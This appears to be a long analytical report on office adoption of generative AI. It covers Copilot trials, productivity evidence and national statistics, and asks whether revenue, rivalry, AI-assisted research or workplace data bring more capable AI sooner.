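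Surveys of workers are therefore better evidence of how many people have used AI, and surveys of firms are better evidence of how many businesses have made it part of their operations. Both kinds of use affect how much time institutions have to adapt. Schools already have to cope with pupils who use ChatGPT, but a court is unlikely to face an insurer's automated decisions until the insurer has changed how it handles claims.

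### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how widely generative AI, the personal computer and the internet were used the same number of years after their introduction. They counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the release of the IBM PC in 1981, and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. The counts include use at home as well as at work.

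| Technology | Date, about three years after the start | Share of US adults under 65 using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1984 | About 20% |
| Internet | 1998 | About 30% |
| Generative AI | August 2025 | About 55% |

AI has clearly spread faster by this measure, but in a sense that is because computers and the internet spread first and made AI much easier to adopt. The first IBM PC cost over $1,500, and a household that wanted the internet in 1998 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. People can use ChatGPT for free on devices they already own.

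The comparison also depends on the starting dates. Apple was selling personal computers in 1977, and universities were using the internet long before 1995, so earlier dates would make the adoption of both technologies look slower. But AI could also be given an earlier date, since developers could use GPT-3 in 2020.

AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. The economist Alan Krueger found that about 25% of American workers used a computer in their jobs in 1984 and 37% in 1989. These figures include people using terminals connected to a large central computer, which many offices had before the PC existed. AI reached 37% of workers in under three years, while computers reached that level eight years after the IBM PC came out. However, Bick and his colleagues, using data up to late 2024, had judged that AI was spreading at work only about as fast as the PC had.

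These comparisons also treat very different kinds of use as equal. A typist who moved to a word processor in 1984 might spend most of the day on it, while someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can count as an AI user. Paid Copilot seats are more comparable to office computers, because employers chose to pay for both. When the two technologies were at a similar age, 6.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 seats had Copilot, while about a quarter of workers had a computer to use. This comparison understates AI adoption because it sets one company's product against every brand of computer, but it suggests that employers' spending on office AI has spread much more slowly than people's use of chatbots.

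### How long it could take

Access now spreads in days or weeks, and paid Copilot seats doubled in the first half of 2026. If they keep doubling every six months, half of today's Microsoft 365 seats will have paid Copilot by early 2028. If Microsoft keeps adding 10 million seats a quarter, reaching half will take until late 2031. We can't tell which path is more likely from only two quarters of growth, one of which included a year-end sales push.

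The time workers spend using AI has recently grown faster than the number of workers who use it. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys, the share of workers who used AI for their jobs rose from about 33% to 37% in the year to August 2025. The share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in nine months, an increase of nearly 40%. Most of the growth in hours therefore seems to have come from existing users using AI more.

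Rebuilding a firm's procedures around AI is probably the slowest part. In October 2026 Nadella said of AI in large organisations that "it's a decade-long thing". Millward and others reported the remark alongside the Copilot figures, but Nadella was answering an analyst's question about demand for AI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. His examples were companies building their own systems, such as Unilever, which had automated its order-taking, and an Austrian bank that showed him more than 20 business processes using AI. He was also contrasting a broad customer base with a business that depends on selling computing power to "four customers".

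The remark is therefore weak evidence about how fast workers will start using Copilot. A company that spends heavily on data centres also has reason to ask investors for patience. But ten years is believable for the kind of change he described. A bank can give every employee an assistant in an afternoon, but to change how it approves loans it must test the new system, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and then repeat this work for each other process it wants to change.

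## Does AI in office software change how much work gets done?

AI assistants save many office workers some time, especially on email and summaries, but there is much less evidence that their employers produce more as a result. Researchers have mostly tracked time, which is easier to measure than the output of, for example, a legal department. The main studies also tested tools from 2023 to early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

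### The Copilot experiment at 66 firms

The best evidence on office software comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot and the rest kept their existing software, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The researchers followed both groups for six months using records that Microsoft's programs collect automatically, such as time spent in Outlook, but they could not see what anyone wrote.

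Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft at the time, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. The company reviewed the paper for privacy, but the authors had full discretion over the results. Random assignment makes it hard to bias the comparison, and several findings were unfavorable to the product. However, the firms had all wanted to be early customers, so they may have been more enthusiastic about the product than most.

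Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, averaged over everyone who had it, including people who hardly opened it. The researchers estimated that regular users, who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. To get the larger figure, they in effect divided the average saving by the share of people whom access turned into regular users, which the two figures imply was about 36%:

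1.3 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

The 3.6-hour estimate attributes the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if people who used Copilot every third week also saved some time. In a November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues instead reported the saving for everyone who used the tool, about 80% of those with access. It was two hours a week in the second half of the experiment, which is probably the better figure. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a Microsoft report on 56 of the firms in the experiment, gave a saving of half an hour a week, but only for reading email.

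Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. They also spent about 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours, and gained almost four hours a week in daytime blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

Copilot hardly changed the time workers spent in Teams video meetings, which stayed at just over five hours a week, even though they used Copilot most in Teams. Workers with Copilot didn't complete significantly more documents either. Among regular users, documents with several contributors took about 25% less time (three days) from creation to completion, but documents written by one person took as long as before. Most participants rarely used Word, so the results for documents are much less precise than those for email.

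### Why inboxes changed and meetings didn't

People might have spent as long in meetings because they fitted more into them, or because nobody can shorten a meeting alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* favoured the second explanation. A worker can reorganise her inbox on her own, but she needs her team's agreement to cancel a meeting, even if Copilot's summary would let her skip it. Workers with Copilot were very slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could do without anyone's agreement.

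The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers checked whether people with more such colleagues changed their shared habits more, and found no significant difference. But even in the half of the sample whose close colleagues had the most access, only 37% of those colleagues had Copilot. So the experiment can't show what happens when everybody has the tool, as at a bank that buys 200,000 licenses.

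Use also varied between firms. Workers with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the least use, and in 75% at the firm with the most. A worker's firm predicted their use much better than their industry or their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. Training or management may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either.

### Minutes saved in the British civil service

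In the last three months of 2024, the British government ran a much larger trial with 20,000 staff at 12 public bodies. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Microsoft publicised this as a "significant productivity boost".

The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. Participants chose a range for how much time they saved each day, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. There was no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered, a little over a third of those with licences. If everyone else saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes. The non-respondents probably saved some time, but people who liked Copilot may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

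The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, grades and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The figure is based on staff's own estimates of their time. Licences had gone to volunteers and to staff whose colleagues nominated them, and nobody had measured how long the tasks took before the trial.

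In the Department for Business and Trade's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 300 of the 1,000 licence holders filled in a diary covering a week's use. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) then counted the time as lost if the person threw away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This reduced the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours per task to half an hour. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The adjustment may be too harsh, since an extra analysis that nobody had time for before may be worth having.

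The department also watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do short exercises. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Exercise | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
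| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually good or bad participant could change the result in any row. But the slides show a general problem with measuring only the time saved. Copilot users finished them nearly eight minutes sooner, which would count as a success in a survey, even though somebody would still have needed to correct the slides.

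The department's usage data also suggest that 26 minutes a day is rather high. Its staff averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If staff elsewhere in the government trial used Copilot about as often, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure. This is plausible for summarising a long report, but the department's own estimate for writing an email was 12 minutes. The people who answered the government survey probably used Copilot more than average, which would explain part of the difference.

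The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, and the non-users it interviewed had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' work. But it had collected little data on this question, so it could easily have missed a real gain.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI helped workers produce much more, some of the gain might eventually show up in their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such effects in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including marketing, software development and teaching, and linked the answers to official monthly records up to December 2024.

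People who used chatbots earned more than people who didn't, but this was already true before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on earnings among daily users or among people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

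This is good evidence against large early effects on pay, but weak evidence about output. In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard reported average time savings of 3% and suggested that little of the gain reached wages. If a worker gets 3% more done and receives a tenth of the gain as pay, her earnings rise by 0.3%, far too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours needn't change either, because workers may spend the time they save on other job tasks, as 85% of users did according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

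The evidence on employment is more mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 working in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings and little change in unemployment in exposed occupations. Both studies compare occupations, rather than AI users with non-users, so their results may also reflect other changes in those occupations. In Denmark, jobs for young workers in exposed occupations also declined, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms' adoption of AI wasn't the cause.

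### How saved time disappears

Suppose an insurer has three clerks who each prepare ten claims a week, and a supervisor who can check 30. An AI assistant lets each clerk prepare 15. The supervisor still approves 30, so the backlog grows by 15 a week. If AI-written claims take longer to check and she can check only 25, the firm settles fewer claims than before, even though every clerk accurately reports spending a third less time on each one.

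The insurer could hire a second supervisor, let clerks approve small claims themselves, or check only a sample. Each of these could raise output, but someone has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and perhaps satisfy a regulator. The workers in the Copilot experiment couldn't make changes like these by themselves.

Waiting can also limit the benefit of faster writing. If a council officer needs one day to write a planning report and then waits two weeks for a surveyor, a lawyer and a monthly committee, halving the writing time may not bring the decision forward. Time saved in small pieces is also hard to use. If 20 people on a team each save 26 minutes a day, the team saves almost nine hours a day, a little more than one full-time job. But the manager can free a person for other work only by redistributing everyone's tasks.

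Checking also takes up some of the saved time. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people using Copilot spent less time checking emails in about half of cases, but more time checking slides in 30%. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks Danish workers described involved reviewing AI output or making sure it complied with rules. For teachers, this included detecting homework that pupils had written with AI, which is extra work whether or not AI saves the teachers any time.

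Some of the benefit is free time rather than output. Some British civil servants used the time they saved to take a lunchtime walk. People who answer fewer emails in the evening also benefit, but measured productivity stays the same if nobody recorded those evening hours.

### What stronger tools may change

All these Copilot trials had ended by March 2025, more than four months before Microsoft added GPT-5. The poor results for spreadsheets and slides are therefore a bad guide to what Copilot can do now.

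Agents could make a bigger difference than better drafts. An agent that collects the figures, updates the spreadsheet and writes the covering note takes over several steps, including some that used to involve waiting for a colleague. In the insurance example, it might also check the routine claims and leave the supervisor only the doubtful ones, if the firm allowed it. But if the firm used agents only to prepare more claims, the supervisor's backlog would grow faster. Programmers already face something similar, because many of the code changes proposed on GitHub now come from agents.

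Experiments on today's tools should give AI agents to whole teams chosen at random, rather than to individuals. They should measure how much work the teams finish, such as claims settled and complaints resolved, and how many errors it contains. Measuring minutes saved will become less informative as people hand over entire tasks.

### The productivity J-curve

*The productivity J-curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a useful new technology can at first seem to have no effect on productivity, or even to reduce it. To benefit from a technology like electricity or computing, firms have to redesign their procedures and train their staff. This work takes time and money, but official statistics mostly don't count better procedures as output.

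For example, a larger insurer might have 100 staff who settle 100,000 claims a year, and might move ten of them off claims for a year to rebuild the process around AI.

| Year | Claims settled | Claims per employee | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 | 1,000 | |
| Reorganisation | 90,000 | 900 | −10% |
| After | 120,000 | 1,200 | +33% |

The recorded fall of 10% overstates the decline, because ten people spent the year making something valuable. The recorded rise of 33% is also too high, since the new process lets the same staff settle only 20% more claims than they did originally. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

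Computers are the usual precedent. Humlum and Vestergaard recall the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". But people can also use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result, because during the dip a technology that will never raise productivity looks much the same as one that eventually will. To tell them apart, we need to know whether firms are reorganising.

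The early evidence is mixed. In Denmark, about a quarter of workers' new AI-related tasks involved integrating AI into the workplace, such as writing policies or building chatbots into procedures, which is the kind of investment the theory describes. But according to Dillon and colleagues, almost no companies in 2023 had planned how generative AI might change their procedures. These companies' lack of gains was probably due more to having barely started than to hidden investment.

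If the theory applies to AI, a firm's recorded gains could appear quite suddenly after years of little visible change, much as use jumps when slow adopters catch up.

### What national productivity figures can show

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated how much US output per hour had grown in the year to the third quarter. This measure is the inflation-adjusted output of nonfarm businesses divided by the hours that everyone in them worked. In December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%.

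This productivity growth is good but not extraordinary. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth slowed to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

A rough calculation suggests how much of this AI might explain. In August 2025, about 37% of American workers used AI for their jobs. If they saved 3% of their time, as Danish users did, and turned all of it into extra output, total output would be about 1.1% higher. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release, that adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year. The true contribution could be larger by now, because the tools are better and people use them more, or smaller, because some of the saved time doesn't go into extra output.

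An effect of that size is very hard to see in the national figures. The December revision alone changed annual growth by 0.3 percentage points and raised annualized third-quarter growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised down the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output, which raised measured productivity.

Even a clear rise in productivity would have several possible causes. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggested that, in the second quarter, firms might have been running more efficiently, using their existing workers better or seeing early benefits from AI. These explanations can't be distinguished using total productivity alone. Productivity also rises if industries that produce a lot per hour grow faster than the rest. A boom in building and running data centres could therefore raise it even if office workers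 got no more done.

Productivity growth also varies by sector. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 5% at non-financial corporations but fell slightly in manufacturing, so different figures could be quoted to support the claim that AI was transforming the economy or that it was doing nothing. The national figures rule out the most extreme claims, because growth would be far above 2.4% if AI had already doubled what the typical office worker produces. To detect a smaller effect, economists would have to compare similar firms that reorganised around AI at different times.

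## Does selling AI to offices bring more powerful AI sooner?

Selling AI to offices probably brings more powerful AI a little sooner, mainly because the revenue helps AI companies pay for computing power. But office software earns only a small part of AI companies' revenue, so it probably speeds up progress by weeks or months rather than years. Some people believe AI can only get good at most work by practising in real workplaces. If so, the effect could be much larger.

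### What forecasters told OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI looked into this before it released GPT-4. The model's system card, from March 2023, discusses "acceleration risk", OpenAI's concern that its releases could start a race in which companies lowered their safety standards, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrived sooner. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way it sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

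The forecasters predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI didn't wait, and it wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has a limited effect, especially when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. ChatGPT, which spread very quickly after a quiet launch, fits this description.

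The passage doesn't include the size of the effect the forecasters expected, and OpenAI called its methods experimental. A six-month delay would count as reducing acceleration whether it held back powerful AI by a week or a year. The forecasters also considered the launch of a leading model, which probably matters much more to rivals and investors than adding the same model to a word processor.

### Revenue and investors

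When an office pays for an AI tool, some of the money covers the cost of running it and the rest can pay for research. Banks and investors also put up more money when sales rise, so an AI company can rent chips before it has earned the revenue to pay for them.

The link between selling AI and developing more powerful AI is easiest to see at Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, almost six times what it spent on staff. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that most of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of the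 year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to calculations in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is more than double its annualised revenue in 2025, so OpenAI was counting on rapid growth, outside money or both. Epoch AI put the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

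Some of this money comes from people betting on future customers. Several banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from their designer, Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Lenders would be unlikely to offer such terms to a laboratory that had impressive demonstrations but no sales.

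Revenue has also been growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in a single quarter in early 2026, but its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, a rate that would multiply it by about 4.6 over a year.

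Office software accounts for a fairly small part of this. At the list price, Microsoft's 30 million paid Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or roughly $6.5 to $8.6 billion after the 20 to 40% discounts many customers were getting. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year. Only some of the Copilot money reaches the model developers, although offices also buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI attributed the 2026 surge in demand particularly to coding and agents. Millward reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects Copilot customers to adopt usage-based payment more slowly than programmers have. The office share may therefore not catch up soon.

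### Why extra money buys less than it seems to

If every AI company has 10% more to spend but factories can't make more chips this year, the companies will mostly bid up the price. Something like this has been happening. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

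A leading company can still get more chips by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they couldn't grow much faster than the supply of chips, however much their customers paid.

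Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, thinks advances in using AI affect timelines almost entirely by bringing investment forward. He argued this in an exchange about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. His opponents said a small group of hobbyists had known the technique for years, and that AI would have improved faster if the labs had heard of it earlier. Christiano replied that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay made almost no difference. He said any effect must have come from changing when companies scaled up their investment. His opponents also thought investment mattered, but they expected early investment to compound.

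Popular products can bring AI investment forward without permanently increasing it. If AI spending can't rise above some ceiling, and these products get it there in 2027 instead of 2029, companies can do larger training runs in 2027 and 2028, but from 2029 they can spend the same amount each year as they would have anyway. They could reach a goal that was already close two years early, but they might reach one that depends on the chips of 2035 hardly any sooner, unless the research done with the early money has lasting benefits.

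### An illustrative estimate

Suppose that some goal needs 1,000 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the software) than companies have now. Computing power grows fourfold a year and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. The goal is then three years away, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. For other growth rates,

Years to the goal = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

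If product revenue lets companies increase their computing power fivefold a year instead of fourfold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year instead of 10-fold, and companies reach the goal about three months sooner. If office software accounts for a fifth of that boost, effective compute grows only 10.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to the goal | Compared with tenfold growth |
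|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.00 | |
| 10.5-fold (office software's share of the boost) | 2.94 | About three weeks sooner |
| 12.5-fold (all product revenue) | 2.73 | About three months sooner |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what investors would do without the products. If they would pay only for computing power to double each year, effective compute would grow fivefold a year and the goal would take 4.3 years. Products that raised growth from fivefold to tenfold a year would then bring the goal forward by more than 15 months, and a fifth of that increase would bring it forward by about five months. These gaps are larger for more distant goals, and would double if the goal needed a million times more effective compute.

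The calculation also assumes that money turns into chips immediately, but Broadcom won't start delivering the chips in the October 2026 deal until 2027. It leaves out the chips that customers use, competition, what companies learn from users, and any tendency for better AI to speed up research. It also leaves out deliberate delays, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, compared with the three weeks gained from office software in the table.

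### Customers use chips too

A sudden rise in office use could slow AI research for a while, because a chip that is summarising an email can't run an experiment at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, to reduce costs.

Over a longer period, paying customers earn Anthropic far more than they cost. If it spent a third of its third-quarter computing bill on serving them, that was $3.3 billion, and its revenue was about five times as much. Some of that revenue could pay for research. The exceptions are free users, who take up chips without paying, and heavy users on flat monthly fees.

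Companies can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model, and the following week the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If office demand suddenly dropped, the spare chips would probably go to research too. But a company that lost its office customers for good would have trouble paying for the chips when its contracts came up for renewal.

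### Rivalry between companies

A successful product can make rivals spend more and move faster, even if the company selling it spends nothing extra on research. Google's hurried response to Microsoft in early 2023 fits this pattern, though only its announcements clearly came sooner. A rival that releases a finished model three months early hasn't necessarily developed it sooner, and may even have delayed further research to prepare the release.

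Meta provides better evidence. According to Epoch AI, it turned sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, promised its research division industry-leading amounts of computing power and offered top researchers enormous pay. But Meta was trying to catch up. Extra spending by a company that is behind brings more powerful AI sooner only if the company overtakes the leaders, frightens them into moving faster or publishes something they can use.

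Competition for customers can also affect rival companies differently. When Anthropic limited its customers' use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own customers' allowance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much computing power, because the company could go bankrupt if demand fell short.

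Rivalry could still matter more than the money, since one launch can affect the plans of five companies at once. But it is very hard to say how much of the rivalry comes from office software, because Microsoft, Google and the others would be competing over chatbots, coding tools and the prospect of much more powerful AI even without it.

### What users teach the developers

Users can show developers where a model fails, as ChatGPT's users did while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, but business contracts put more limits on what developers can use. Microsoft promises not to train models on Copilot customers' data, and OpenAI has made similar commitments. In March 2023 it stopped training on data sent through its API unless developers opted in, and it made a similar promise to businesses when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise that August. Under terms like these, a firm's contracts and spreadsheets aren't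 used for training unless the firm agrees. The terms don't cover work documents that employees paste into their personal accounts.

Developers can still learn from complaints. Suppose an insurer reports that an agent keeps misreading tables in scanned claims. The developer can't train on those claims, but it can pay people to make 500 similar ones and let the model practise on them. The company Mechanize already builds practice tasks for AI developers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, writes that each task takes an engineer a week and targets a single failure observed in a leading model.

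Microsoft may also be learning which models suit which jobs. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task. This probably helps Microsoft improve Copilot, but the companies that develop the models benefit only if Microsoft shares what it learns.

Selling AI to offices has probably had little effect on timelines so far. AI has improved fastest at coding, and AI companies had a huge amount of public code to train models on before they sold any coding agents. Feedback from offices seems more useful for fixing product faults than for making the next model generally more capable.

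### AI that helps to develop AI

Automating AI research requires only that AI companies use the models themselves. If a model can find faults in training code or run experiments, its developer can use it for that work even if no law firm or other office has adopted it.

This kind of use has grown quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every working day of their own. In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents given research tasks by staff finished them without anyone stepping in.

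| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some used up to $23,000.

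These figures mostly measure activity. A researcher can run ten agents all day without getting a useful result, and people at OpenAI complained about the agents' poor judgement. They sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

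Anthropic instead measured the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company weighted tasks by how long they would take people, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. In one week in July, AI-led work used about 12% of the computing power for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

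The evaluation group METR investigated whether all this had made development faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than the measurement supports, because progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier ones. METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

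Still, office software is likely to have a far smaller effect than that. If all AI development went 1.9 times as fast, a goal three years away would arrive in about 19 months, which is 17 months sooner. The estimate for office software is three weeks sooner.

Other parts of the work can limit the gain. If a researcher spends half her week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting results, agents that write all the code instantly can at most double the number of projects she finishes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to model how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

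### Algorithms and computing power

If better algorithms drive most progress, revenue may matter less than the estimate suggests. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of calculations used.

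Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^26 calculations would take around 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent 70 times as much on computing in a single quarter. A company could pay for a run of this size without selling anything to offices.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms because they have to try many ideas that fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* includes the estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. So revenue still helps, but more by paying for experiments than for one enormous training run.

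Some important ideas need very little computing power to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. But among the innovations that used significant computing power, the amount required doubled every year. If that continues, research will depend more on backing from rich companies, and customers' money will matter more.

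### Does AI need practice in real workplaces?

Reed thinks that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is good at everything, because models mostly become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left millions of examples of finished code, and a computer can test whether new code runs. There is no comparable record of people negotiating a deal or managing a company. The internet has plenty of advice on both, but Reed compares learning from it to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

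Learning more efficiently from examples wouldn't solve this if the right examples don't exist. He also doesn't expect simulations to replace them. An AI in a data centre can write a practice negotiation and grade it highly, but it can't check whether a real customer would have signed. Customers may not know either until someone makes them an offer. Even in coding, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. A model that kept improving on such tests might look superhuman in the laboratory but perform poorly in real use.

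If this is right, office deployment could speed up AI progress far more through the data it provides than through its revenue. Suppose an AI needs data on how three years of insurance claims turn out, including the appeals, before it can reliably decide new ones. If insurers start using it in 2027, the data will be ready in 2030, but if they start in 2029, it won't be ready until 2032, however many chips the developer owns. Adopting the AI two years later would therefore delay this capability by two years, while revenue from the same insurers might shift timelines by a few days.

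Reed admits that he makes some of his claims rather flippantly. Developers also have ways around the problem. They can hire experienced claims handlers to write realistic cases and mark the answers, much as OpenAI used work from 44 occupations in its GDPval test. They could get outcomes from old records, if insurers agreed to sell them. They could also set up their own insurance company, which Reed thinks is a plausible way to get the experience they need.

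The most serious problem for Reed's argument is that an AI might learn on the job as well as people do. A good new employee doesn't need three years of a firm's records before becoming useful. If AI researchers, human or artificial, found a way for a model to learn a new job in a few weeks, earlier office use would give it only a small head start. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. That is reasonable, but the testing might require only a few hundred workplaces rather than most of the economy.

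His argument also matters less for some kinds of powerful AI than for others. Superhuman programming and AI research might not require any experience of insurance, and an AI with only those abilities could still be very dangerous or very valuable. Managing a large company probably does need experience that no laboratory has.

Selling Copilot to more offices wouldn't be enough for Reed's mechanism to work, either. Developers also need to learn whether the AI's decisions turned out well, and most of that information belongs to customers whose contracts keep it out of training. Researchers could test the mechanism by comparing occupations where customers share their results with developers to similar occupations where they don't. If models improved much faster where customers share results, that would be good evidence that practice in real workplaces is speeding up AI.

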